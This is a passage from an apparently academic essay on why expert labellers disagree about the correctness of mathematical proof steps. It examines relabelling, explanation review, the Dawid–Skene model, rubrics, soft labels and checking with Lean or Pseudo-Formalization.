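The double grading in ProofBench, a collection of graded competition proofs, raises the same doubt. Ma and colleagues had more than one expert grade 41% of the solutions on the 0–7 scale, and the experts' scores were within a point of each other 87.5% of the time. If two scores differed by more than a point, the experts discussed their reasons and had to agree on one of four bands: incorrect (0), partial progress (1–3), nearly complete (4–6) or fully correct (7).

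The bands allow for some difference in standards, since 4 and 6 both count as nearly complete. But two scores can fall in different bands and still be too close to trigger a discussion, as when A gives the n³ − n proof 7 points and B takes off one for the missing remark in step 3. Ma and colleagues report that the final scores reflect a consensus, so the experts may have settled such cases anyway.

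The experts worked together in meeting rooms and could see an AI model's judgement of each proof. Two experts might therefore agree because both followed the AI's judgement or because one yielded to the other, and nobody can tell either case from genuine persuasion by looking at the final score.

A project could estimate how often labellers withdraw labels out of deference by mixing in some objections it knows to be wrong. If labellers withdraw 30% of their labels after a sound objection and 20% after a wrong one, many of the withdrawals after sound objections are probably deference too. Hiding objectors' names should reduce deference, and keeping the original labels lets others check for it later.

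### Repeating the step later

A labeller who relabels a step some weeks later without seeing the old label will usually correct a slip. If labellers slip on 4% of steps, independently each time, a labeller who slipped the first time has a 96% chance of labelling the step correctly the second time. This assumes the labeller has forgotten the step and kept the same standard.

Whether a labeller gives a step the same label twice does not reliably show whether the label is a mistake. Someone who believes that the product of two divisors of a number always divides it will make the same mistake every time, accepting the inference that a number divisible by 4 and 6 is divisible by 24. PRM800K's instructions leave the boundary between Great and Okay open in some cases, such as the list of powers of 2, so a labeller could mark the same step Great in March and Okay in May and follow the instructions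 both times.

A labeller's standard can also drift. A labeller who has spent a month reading careless proofs may have become stricter. The project can check for this by giving the labeller some undisputed steps of the same type again, since drift should change those labels as well.

Chew, Eckman and colleagues (2026), in *From Ground Truth to Measurement*, describe these influences with a statistical model. A label depends on how difficult the item is, on the labeller's stable tendencies, and on passing conditions such as tiredness. If people can legitimately read the same item differently, the model also includes each person's own reading. Repeating the labelling later removes only the effect of passing conditions, because a difficult step is still difficult and a strict labeller is probably still strict.

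### Judging written explanations

Weber-Genzel and colleagues built VariErr, a dataset for natural language inference, which is the task of deciding whether one sentence follows from another. Four annotators labelled 500 items and wrote a one-sentence explanation for each label. At least a month later, they judged all 1,933 explanations, including their own, without seeing who had written them. A label counts as an error if every annotator who gave it rejects their own explanation for it.

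One text states that a newspaper's price for preprints might be as low as 5 or 6 cents. The annotators had to decide whether it follows that preprints can cost as much as $5. One annotator said yes and explained, "5 dollars for a piece of newspaper." All four annotators later rejected this explanation, including its writer, who had presumably misread cents as dollars.

Another annotator thought the text contradicted the $5 price because it gives 5 or 6 cents. This annotator, too, later rejected their own explanation. They may have changed their mind after reading a third explanation, which was that the text gives only the lowest price. Two of the other three annotators accepted the rejected explanation, but the label still counts as an error because the writer's own verdict decides.

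The annotators withdrew 221 of their explanations, about 11%. When Weber-Genzel and colleagues removed these, agreement rose from 0.35 to 0.50 on a version of Krippendorff's alpha. Agreement should rise somewhat when people drop labels that others didn't share. The average number of different labels per item fell from 1.76 to 1.50, so much of the variation came from labels that at least one annotator still stood by a month later.

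Chew and colleagues analysed the same data and found that the odds of annotators rejecting their own explanations varied greatly from person to person but hardly at all from item to item. Some annotators may have made more mistakes, or they may just have been more willing to admit them. With only four annotators, one of them an author of the study, the data can't distinguish between these possibilities.

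A mistake is easier to tell from a difference of standard in mathematics, because other people can often check a labeller's explanation. If B rejects step 1 on the grounds that the product equals n³ + n, the explanation is false whether or not B admits it. If B rejects step 3 because the writer gives no reason for it, the explanation is true, and A can agree with it and still pass the step. A and B then agree on the facts but differ in what they require of the writer.

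A correct label can also have a bad explanation. A labeller who passes step 3 because "2 and 3 both divide the product, so 6 does" may be relying on the false rule about divisors. The label is right by A's standard, but the labeller will probably make mistakes on other steps.

Nobody seems to have tried the method on reasoning steps. Weber-Genzel and colleagues expect it to work for other tasks but did not test this. They also took their items from a set that people were known to disagree about, so the share of withdrawn labels may differ in ordinary labelling work.

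### Relabelling under a fixed rule

If A and B seem to differ over a rule, the project can write out both versions and ask each labeller to label the step under each version. For step 3, the rules might be "pass a true inference if a typical reader could supply the missing reason" and "pass an inference only if the writer states the reason". If A and B both pass the step under the first rule and both fail it under the second, they disagreed about the standard. If they still differ under the same rule, one of them may be misapplying it, or the rule may be unclear on some point, such as who the typical reader is.

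Asking for both labels is better than announcing one rule and relabelling. If the project announces A's rule and B complies, that doesn't show why B disagreed before. Relabelling also gives everyone a second look, which removes slips whatever the rule is. To separate the effect of the new rule from that of the second look, the project can have some labellers relabel under the old instructions. Any extra agreement among those who got the new rule is then probably due to the rule.

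Annotators can still disagree when they have written rules. In *MathDebugger* (Liang, Qiang and colleagues, 2025), annotators marked errors in computer-generated mathematics problems and answers, and sorted them by type. Under one rule, an error is logical if the first equation is wrong, and computational if the equation is right but the arithmetic is wrong. Under another, annotators label only the earliest error that invalidates the solution.

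Agreement by type, measured by a version of kappa for several labellers, ranged from 0.69 to 0.91. It was lowest for contradictory conditions in the harder problems. Liang and colleagues attribute the low values to real ambiguity at the boundaries between types. That is plausible, but contradictions in hard problems are also easy to miss, so some of the disagreement could have come from oversights.

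### Asking a stronger judge

A stronger judge can be a more experienced mathematician or a more capable AI model. Using one works well for questions of fact, such as whether n³ + n is the right product. For a question of standards, someone needs to tell the judge which standard to apply. Otherwise the judge will use their own, and the result will show only that one more person or model agrees with A or B.

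In *Cost-Effective Automated Judging of Natural-Language Mathematical Proofs* (Grayzel, 2026), three inexpensive AI models graded 1,000 Olympiad solutions that human experts had already graded. A solution passed if all three models gave it at least 6 points out of 7. This verdict differed from the human one in 121 cases. Grayzel then had GPT-5.5, a stronger model, regrade 40 of these without seeing the earlier grades. Its verdict matched the human one in 22 cases and that of the cheaper models in 18.

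Forty coin tosses could easily split 22 to 18. Cases where only the human had failed the solution were also over-represented in the sample. When the sample is weighted to match all 121 cases, the estimated share for the cheaper judges is about 48%. The stronger judge's verdicts therefore give little reason to think that either side was usually wrong.

The explanations are more informative than the count. GPT-5.5 typically reconstructed the argument, accepted its outline, and based its verdict on one technical point, such as whether an Olympiad solution may cite a classical theorem without proof. A more capable model can check more reliably whether the theorem applies, but competition rules and customs determine whether a contestant may cite it.

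Other disputes came from the scoring scale. The AI judges could give only 0, 1, 6 or 7, while the human experts could give any whole number from 0 to 7. In 45 cases the AI judges passed a solution that the human had failed, and in 32 of these the human had given it 4 or 5. An AI judge that agreed a solution was worth 5 would have had to give it 1 or 6, and 6 is a pass. The judge and the human could therefore reach different verdicts even if they applied the same standard and neither made a mistake.

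Graders can also agree on a verdict but disagree about how good the work is. When GPT-5.5 agreed with the human that such a solution should fail, it gave 0 or 1, on average 2.9 points away from the human's score.

AI judges also vary from run to run. Grayzel ran one of the cheaper models four times on the same 200 solutions, and its agreement with the human verdicts ranged from 82.9% to 87.5%. A project that uses a model to settle disputes should therefore run it more than once and compare its answers under each of the competing rules.

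Other annotators' views are not a reliable test of a mistake either. In VariErr, Weber-Genzel and colleagues ranked each label by how many judgements from other annotators supported it. Of the 100 labels with the least support, 47 were errors by their definition, but at least one annotator still stood by each of the other 53.

### What the Dawid–Skene model assumes

Some projects look for unreliable labellers statistically instead of examining each dispute. A well-known method is the model Dawid and Skene proposed in 1979. It assumes that every step has one true label, which nobody observes directly, and that each labeller reports it with some rate of error. The model estimates the true labels and the error rates together.

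In the simplest version, labeller j has a single error rate eⱼ. Let yᵢⱼ be the label that labeller j gives to step i, and let π be the share of steps that are truly incorrect. The likelihood, which is the probability of all the observed labels, is

L = ∏ᵢ [ π · ∏ⱼ P(yᵢⱼ | incorrect) + (1 − π) · ∏ⱼ P(yᵢⱼ | correct) ],

where P(yᵢⱼ | t) is 1 − eⱼ if yᵢⱼ matches the true label t, and eⱼ if it doesn't. Multiplying over the labellers assumes that they err independently once the true label is fixed.

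A computer can look for the values that make L largest by repeating two calculations until the numbers stop changing. It first uses the current error rates to calculate the probability that each step is incorrect, then uses those probabilities to update π and the error rates.

Suppose five labellers mark 100 steps, each applying their own standard without mistakes. Of the steps, 70 are true and fully justified, 10 are false, and 20 are true but unproved. Three lenient labellers mark the unproved steps correct, and two strict ones mark them incorrect. All five agree about the other 80.

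The model can explain the 20 disputed steps in two main ways. If the steps are correct, the two strict labellers each have an error rate of 20% and the three lenient ones make no errors. If the steps are incorrect, the lenient labellers each have the 20% error rate instead. A labeller with 20 errors in 100 steps lowers the log-likelihood by about 50, so the likelihood is higher with two such labellers than with three. Including the terms for π, the log-likelihood is about −133 if the steps are correct and −211 if they are incorrect. The model therefore labels all 20 steps as correct and estimates that the strict pair get a fifth of their labels wrong.

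Now suppose one lenient labeller adopts the strict standard. The totals become about −183 if the disputed steps are correct and −161 if they are incorrect. All 20 estimated labels change, although the steps are the same and nobody has made a mistake.

The model also produces very high confidence. Even if each lenient labeller had an error rate of 2%, the original labels would favour "correct" for a disputed step by (0.98³ × 0.2²) / (0.02³ × 0.8²), or more than 7,000 to 1. Such confidence would make sense if five people had independently tried to detect the same fact, but here three people are applying one standard and two are applying another.

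Dawid and Skene's full model gives each labeller two error rates, one for missing errors and one for rejecting correct steps. In this example it fits best if the strict pair are right, with a log-likelihood of about −118, against −128 if the lenient three are right. The data are slightly more likely if three labellers each missed 20 of 30 incorrect steps than if two each rejected 20 of 90 correct ones. The result can also depend on where the calculation starts. If it starts from the majority label for each step, it stays with the lenient answer, but if it starts by treating each disputed step as 60% likely to be correct, it moves to the strict one. The full model doesn't settle the dispute any better, because it still assumes that each step has one true label.

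The model doesn't fit the labels. If the two strict labellers made independent errors on 20% of steps, they would both be wrong on about 4 steps in 100, and exactly one of them would be wrong on about 32. In the example, they are both "wrong" on 20 steps and never disagree with each other.

### What independent slips look like

Suppose instead that all five labellers share a standard but each slips on a random 4% of steps. Any two of them give the same label when both are right or both slip, which happens on about 92% of steps (0.96² + 0.04²). The table compares this case with the five labellers who had two standards.

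| For 100 steps and five labellers | Two standards | Independent slips |
|---|---|---|
| Average agreement between pairs | 88% | 92% |
| Steps on which anyone disagrees | 20 | about 18 |
| Usual split | 3 against 2 | 4 against 1 |
| Who is in the minority | the same two people | anyone |
| Disputed steps that are true but unproved | all 20 | about 4 |

The two cases have similar rates of agreement but different patterns. When labellers make independent mistakes, a majority vote mislabels fewer than one step in a thousand, and the Dawid–Skene model's assumptions hold. When they use two different standards, the vote shows only which standard more of them use.

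Disagreements that cluster on one type of step don't prove that labellers hold different standards, because slips also cluster on steps that are hard for everyone, such as long calculations. The evidence is stronger if the same labellers always take the same side. But two labellers who learned the same false theorem would also always agree with each other, so somebody still has to check the mathematics.

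Chew and colleagues propose a formal test for such patterns. Labellers judge whether one another's labels are valid, as in VariErr, and the researchers fit the equation

log-odds that judge k accepts labeller i's label for item j = α + labellerᵢ + judgeₖ + itemⱼ + pairᵢₖ.

The pair term is large if particular people accept each other's labels more often than their general habits explain. If the item term varies most, some items are hard for everybody, and it is reasonable to assume that each item has one true label. If the labeller and pair terms vary most, people probably apply different standards.

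In the example with two standards, the two strict labellers would accept each other's labels for the disputed steps and might reject the other labellers' labels. But they would accept everyone's labels for the remaining 80 steps, which would make this pattern harder to detect, so it would be better to run the test separately for each type of step. Five labellers also form only 20 ordered pairs, too few to estimate precisely how much pairs vary.

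### One standard or several

Once a project's organisers know that its labellers have different standards, they can enforce one or record several. Röttger and colleagues (2022) call the first approach prescriptive and the second descriptive. Organisers who take the prescriptive approach tell labellers which view to apply and treat departures from it as mistakes, while those who take the descriptive approach ask for labellers' own views and keep the differences.

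Liang and colleagues took the prescriptive approach. They wrote rules for the disputed cases, sent remaining disagreements to experts, and dropped the work of any annotator who matched the settled labels less than 90% of the time. In the example with two standards, each strict labeller matches the majority on only 80 of 100 steps, so a project that used majority labels with the same cut-off would drop both. Dropping them is defensible if the instructions told everyone to pass steps that are true but unproved. If they didn't, the project would remove careful labellers for choosing a reading that the instructions allowed, and agreement among the remaining three would rise to 100%.

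Enforcing one standard suits a project with a definite use. A competition grader needs to know whether a contestant may cite a theorem, and training a process reward model requires a consistent target. But later users can't recover the labels that another standard would have produced.

Labels made under several standards show where those standards differ only if the project records which standard each label follows. If two of five labellers reject step 3, a developer might train a model to give it a 40% chance of being wrong. That number could come from five unsure labellers or from two who had a stricter rule, and it would change if the project hired different people. It is more useful to record that the inference is true, that the writer gives no reason for it, and that the step passes under the lenient rule and fails under the strict one.

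A descriptive project that records several standards should still correct labellers' mistakes. If B's label for step 1 rests on bad algebra, it is wrong under every standard.

### A procedure for a disputed step

The order of the tests matters, because a labeller who has heard the other side can no longer give an independent reason. A project could proceed as follows:

1. Check that the labellers judged the same text, on the same scale, and meant the same step. This removes disputes like those caused by the missing scores of 2 to 5.
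2. Before any discussion, have each labeller privately write down what is wrong with the step, or why it passes, and what rule they applied.
3. Check every factual claim in these reasons by calculation, by looking for a counterexample, or by looking up the theorem. If a label depends on a false claim, it is a labelling mistake.
4. Show each labeller the other's reason without a name. If someone withdraws, ask whether they changed their mind about the step or about the rule. Only a change of mind about the step points to a mistake.
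5. If both keep their labels, write out the two rules and have both people label the step under each. If they agree under each rule, they had a difference of standard.
6. If they disagree under the same rule, ask a further judge to apply that rule, and to report whether it settles the case. If it doesn't, the instruction is underspecified.
7. Look at other steps of the same type. If the same people are always on opposite sides, the project should settle the rule for the whole type, not just for this step.
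8. Enforce one rule or record both, and then relabel every step of that type, including those that nobody disputed.

The last check needs to include undisputed steps because some may have had only lenient labellers. For step 3 of the n³ − n proof, A and B would probably reach the fifth stage and agree there that the step passes under one rule and fails under the other.

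## Can the standard be fixed in advance?

Finding the cause of a dispute can take several rounds of questions about a single step, so people running a labelling project would rather prevent disputes than settle them. They can write more detailed instructions, replace one broad question about each step with several narrow ones, keep every labeller's answer instead of picking one, or have a computer check the steps.

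### More detailed instructions

A detailed instruction settles how to mark a type of case before any labeller sees one. In *Evaluating AI Grading on Real-World Handwritten College Mathematics*, Yu, Liu and colleagues (2026) had language models grade calculus quizzes. One student began integrating s ln s the wrong way, left the attempt on the page, and then solved the problem correctly. A model took off one of the three points for the false start. After the researchers added an instruction not to penalise false starts that the student later corrects, the model gave full marks.

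People who share a detailed rubric can still disagree often. Two human reviewers used the same criterion-by-criterion rubric to grade 171 answers from 57 of the quizzes. They gave the same score only about 45% of the time, and Yu and colleagues report that differences of several score levels were common. Partial credit makes exact agreement harder. One of the study's sample rubrics allows half points, so a 3-point question has seven possible scores. The judges for the Open Proof Corpus agreed about twice as often, but they only had to decide whether a proof passed.

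Suppose a rubric for the n³ − n exercise gives one point for the factorisation, one for finding the multiples of 2 and 3, and one for noting that 2 and 3 are coprime. A and B would now both withhold the third point from the four-step proof, even if A thinks this is petty. But the next solution might read "so 6 divides the product, by the divisibility rule for 6." The rubric doesn't cover this, so A and B have to use their own judgment again.

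The project can add a ruling for each new case, which helps if similar cases recur, as they do in a calculus course. Yu and colleagues built a small library of rubrics for common types of problem and had a language model adapt the closest one to each new problem. They report that the adapted rubrics typically need only light editing. Research problems seldom repeat in this way.

Even a checklist leaves room for the grader's judgment. In another quiz, a student had to sum a geometric series. The student found the correct first term, 4/729, and the correct ratio, 2/3, but used muddled notation around them and did not simplify the answer to 4/243. The AI grader gave 3 points out of 3 under a flexible rubric based on whether the reasoning is coherent, and 2 under a fixed rubric with one point for each of three components. It took off half a point for the summation, which is defensible because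 the fixed rubric requires the simplified value. It took off the other half point for the notation around the first term, although the rubric gives a full point for computing that term correctly.

When independent reviewers checked the AI's grading more widely, they found that it sometimes penalised valid methods that the rubric didn't list. It was also too lenient with explanations that followed the familiar steps but contained wrong reasoning.

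### Separate questions about each step

Instead of writing a longer definition of "incorrect", a project can drop the word. It can ask whether the step is false, whether a needed reason is missing, whether the text needs correcting, and whether the step is useful. A and B could both accept these answers for the four-step proof and the added remark that n³ − n is also even:

| Step | False? | Reason missing? | Text needs correcting? | Useful? |
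|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1. The factorisation | no | no | no | yes |
| 2. The multiples of 2 and 3 | no | yes | no | yes |
| 3. Hence 6 divides the product | no | yes | no | yes |
| 4. So 6 divides k³ − k | no | no | yes | yes |
| Added remark: n³ − n is also even | no | no | no | no |

The dispute over step 4 disappears, as it does with separate marks for soundness and wording. A and B agree that the writer gives no reason for steps 2 and 3. Each developer who uses the labels can then decide whether that counts as an error, and no one has to relabel the steps.

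This works only if A and B agree on when a step needs a reason. Step 1 gives no reason either, since the writer doesn't multiply out the product. A and B both answer "no" there because they think the step needs none, but they could disagree about a longer calculation.

A project can reduce this problem by recording what kind of reason is missing. Barkallah, Bailey and colleagues (2026), in *Pseudo-Formalization for Automatic Proof Verification*, have an AI verifier sort the faults it finds into three classes:

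- a genuine gap, which would take a substantive new argument to close;
- an acceptable elision, where the step is correct and an expert would find it obvious or not expect a reason;
- a local repair, where the stated reason is wrong but a small correction fixes it.

Step 3 is probably an acceptable elision as written. If the writer had justified it by the false rule about divisors, it would need a local repair. Labellers could still disagree about what is obvious to an expert.

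No published figures seem to exist for how much longer separate labels take. The extra time depends on how much of the work is reading and checking. At Hard2Verify's sixteen minutes per step, one more minute for the extra questions would add about 6%, or 31 hours. For PRM800K, where a step should take about 30 seconds to verify, another 15 seconds for each of the 800,000 steps would add more than 3,300 hours.

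More questions also give labellers more chances to disagree. If two labellers agree 95% of the time on each of four questions, and their disagreements on different questions are independent, they give the same four answers for only 81% of steps. A project can save time by asking the extra questions only about steps that at least one labeller marks wrong, which would be 16 of the 100 steps that A and B labelled in the earlier example.

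### Keeping every label

A project that doesn't want to choose between its labellers can train a checker on the spread of their labels. Suppose three of five labellers pass step 3. A majority vote turns this into a training target of 1, while keeping the spread gives a target of q = 0.6. If the checker gives the step a probability p of being correct, a common measure of its error in training is

loss = −[q log p + (1 − q) log(1 − p)].

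This is smallest when p = q. A checker trained on the spread of votes therefore learns to give such steps a probability of about 0.6, while one trained on the majority vote learns to give them a probability close to 1.

Some recent checkers train on fractional labels, but these come from models rather than people. *Efficient Process Reward Modeling via Contrastive Mutual Information* (2026) bases them on how far a step shifts a model's predictions towards the correct answer and away from a wrong one. *FreePRM* (2025) first labels every step in a solution as correct or incorrect according to whether the final answer is right. It then lets the checker assign some probability to a third "buffer" category for ambiguous steps, although the checker may learn to put every step there.

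Other projects remove variation in how steps are scored. *ReARTeR* (2025) estimates how often continuations from a step succeed, then labels the step 1 if the share is above one half and 0 otherwise. Steps with success rates of 55% and 95% therefore get the same label. *Towards Robust Process Reward Modeling via Noise-aware Learning* (2026) calls step correctness "an intrinsic property" and has the model correct labels that seem wrong. This makes sense for its target, errors caused by sampling continuations, but applying it to human labels could erase real differences between annotators' standards.

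No step checker published in 2025 or 2026 seems to have been trained or tested on the spread of human labels, so it is unclear how well the idea would work for reasoning steps.

One predictable problem is that multiplying step scores, as Lightman and colleagues did, treats rejections of different steps as independent, even when they come from the same standard. Suppose the same two strict labellers out of five reject both step 2 and step 3. Each step then has a pass rate of 0.6, and multiplying these gives 0.36, yet 60% of the labellers would pass both steps. To avoid this, the project has to record who gave each label or, better, which rule they followed.

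The spread of labels could also be useful in tests. If five experts give a solution the first-error labels −1, −1, 2, 2 and 1, ProcessBench discards it because no three agree. A benchmark could keep it and give a checker 0.4 points for answering −1 or 2, 0.2 for 1, and nothing for any other answer. But five labels give only a rough estimate of what experts think. If 60% of all qualified labellers would pass a step, a random panel of five would reject it by majority vote about 32% of the time.

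### Checking steps in Lean

A proof assistant such as Lean settles whether a formal statement follows from its premises, but someone has to write that statement. One translator might render step 3 as "if 2 and 3 both divide m, then 6 divides m," which Lean's automatic procedure for integer arithmetic proves at once. Another translator, trying to capture the rule behind the step, might write "if a and b both divide m, then ab divides m," which is false. The original text fits both versions, so A and B could now argue about the translation.

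Translating step 4 into Lean removes the slip that A and B were arguing about, because the translator has to decide whether k means n or any integer. Lean can prove the statement either way.

Fixed rules can translate simple language into Lean. *Conflict-Aware Fusion* (2025) used a rule-based translator on simple logic problems, and Lean's results agreed with 99.0% of the answers labelled true. Mathematical prose is much less regular, so projects usually have a language model translate it. *Magenta* (2026) has an AI judge check whether a Lean statement faithfully expresses the question and the proposed answer. The judge must approve a faithful statement even if the answer is wrong, which helps stop a translator from silently correcting mistakes. But a faithful statement still leaves open how much of an unstated reason Lean may supply.

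Liu, Yuan and colleagues (2025), in *Safe*, applied formal checking to individual steps. A language model wrote a Lean statement for each step of a solution, and a second model had up to 16 attempts to prove it. Each step ended in one of four states:

- it needs no verification;
- the translation failed;
- the translation succeeded and the prover found a proof;
- the translation succeeded but the prover found no proof.

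The prover succeeded on 81.2% of 30,809 statements. Its failures on the other 18.8% are not all errors in the reasoning, because the translation may be wrong or the prover too weak. Liu and colleagues therefore trained a small neural network to turn the sequence of states into one score for the whole solution, rather than using the states as step labels. For one model's answers to competition problems, combining this score with a process reward model raised the accuracy of picking the best of five attempts from 58.1% to 60.0%. It also took four to eight times as many model queries as a process reward model.

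Language models have since become much better at such proofs. In *ProofGap*, GPT-5.6 Sol had eight attempts at each of 280 claims from worked exercises and proved 246 of them, or 88%. Every claim has a known Lean proof, so the other 34 were provable too. A labeller who treated a failed proof as an error would have wrongly rejected 12% of these claims. Wrong rejections would be more common for steps that contain several claims. If the model had an independent 88% chance of proving each of three claims, it would prove all three only 68% of the time.

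A successful proof can also reveal little about the written reasoning. *Learning to Generate Formally Verifiable Step-by-Step Logic Reasoning via Structured Formal Intermediaries* (2026) describes an attempt to train a model to write a Lean proof after reasoning through a logic problem. Only 13.77% of the outputs passed on one test set and 4.35% on another. The proofs that passed were typically a single automatic command that bore little resemblance to the written steps, so Lean confirmed the conclusion but not the way the model reached it.

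A project can limit what Lean fills in by limiting the automatic commands. *LeanTutor* (2025) describes a tutoring system in which a model translates each step of a student's proof into exactly one command from a given list. A labelling project could similarly count a step as justified if a fixed list of commands can prove it. Step 3 would pass if the list included the procedure for integer arithmetic, but fail if it contained only basic rules of logic. Labellers who used the same translation and the same list would always get the same result.

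The result might not match what mathematicians expect, though. A set of standard automatic commands proved only 11.2% of the claims in *ProofGap*, which come from published solutions to textbook exercises. If a project used those commands as its standard, labellers would have to reject most of the reasoning in an ordinary textbook.

AI-written proofs of major theorems now often come with Lean versions. A Lean version certifies the theorem but not every sentence of the written proof, because the formal proof can fill a gap, correct a mistake or use a different argument. A labeller who knows the theorem is true may therefore still have to judge whether one paragraph of the written proof supports the next.

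### Pseudo-Formalization

Barkallah and colleagues designed Pseudo-Formalization for proofs that are too hard to translate into Lean. It keeps the proof in ordinary mathematical language but divides it into parts that a model can check separately:

1. A language model rewrites the proof as modules, each with its premises, conclusion and proof. It must not repair the argument or add missing reasons.
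2. The model compares the modules with the original, without judging the mathematics, and rewrites the proof if they don't match.
3. The model checks each module separately, assuming that the earlier results it uses are correct.
4. A final stage, the calibrator, receives all the objections and a description in words of how strict to be. It discards objections that only the rewriting caused and gives a verdict.
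5. The process runs several times, and an objection in any run is enough to reject the proof or step.

For step 3 of the n³ − n proof, the module's premises would be that n is an integer and that 2 and 3 each divide at least one of the three factors. Its conclusion would be that 6 divides the product, and its proof would be empty. The verifier might report the missing remark that 2 and 3 are coprime as an acceptable elision. The calibrator could pass the step if its instructions allow routine omissions, or fail it if they require every condition to be stated. A's and B's standards would be two settings of one system, and a developer could see which setting produced a label.

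Each setting is still a written instruction, and small changes in wording matter. For competition problems, Barkallah and colleagues prompt the verifier to reject a proof that uses a term with different meanings and not to resolve the ambiguity itself. For research problems, they prompt it to accept any coherent reading on which the proof works. The verifier could reject the stray k in step 4 under the first prompt and should accept it under the second.

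Pseudo-Formalization did better than a model that read the whole proof and judged it directly. On Hard2Verify, both methods found about 90% of the incorrect steps after eight runs, but Pseudo-Formalization wrongly flagged 28% fewer steps per proof. However, it cost about nine times as much ($264 versus $30 for eight runs on 200 solutions).

This result depended on the calibrator. When it had to accept every objection from the verifier, the system did worse than the direct judge. This is partly because the calibrator also rechecks the original steps and can find errors the verifier missed, so the drop doesn't measure the effect of strictness alone.

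Barkallah and colleagues also tested the system on 100 research papers with 109 errors that the papers' authors had later corrected. Pseudo-Formalization again did better than the direct judge, but both methods missed roughly 40% of the errors after eight runs. Objections that matched none of the 109 errors were not necessarily wrong, because a paper may contain errors its authors never reported.

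### Why only 16 First Proof solutions remained

For a test with more detailed labels, Barkallah and colleagues used the referee reports that Abouzaid and colleagues collected for the second batch of First Proof. On the organisers' advice, they dropped one system's solutions from the original 39 because each contained many errors. They kept a remaining solution only if every referee called it essentially flawless or every referee asked for major revisions. This left 16 solutions, of which 3 were correct and 13 were flawed, with 24 separate errors. The flawed group presumably includes rejected solutions, because First Proof's editors gave only three solutions a verdict of major revisions.

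In a single run, Pseudo-Formalization found 66% of these errors and the direct judge found 54%, a difference of about three errors. Roughly three quarters of each method's objections matched an error the referees had reported. A language model decided what counted as a match. When the researchers checked eight matches credited to Pseudo-Formalization, they disagreed with two, so its true detection rate may be lower.

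Barkallah and colleagues had a good reason to keep only solutions on which the referees agreed. A test needs an answer key, and if one referee calls a proof flawless and another wants major revisions, either verdict from the system would match one of them. But the selection also removed every solution for which any referee asked for minor revisions. Those solutions are the most likely to contain small gaps and harmless slips, where the strictness setting matters most.

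The test therefore measures how well the system finds errors in clearly flawed proofs, not whether its adjustable threshold can reproduce different standards. The main experiments also varied the number of runs, not the strictness for the same proofs. Researchers could test the threshold by running the system on the disputed solutions with a strict and a lenient setting, then checking whether each setting consistently matches the referees who hold that standard.
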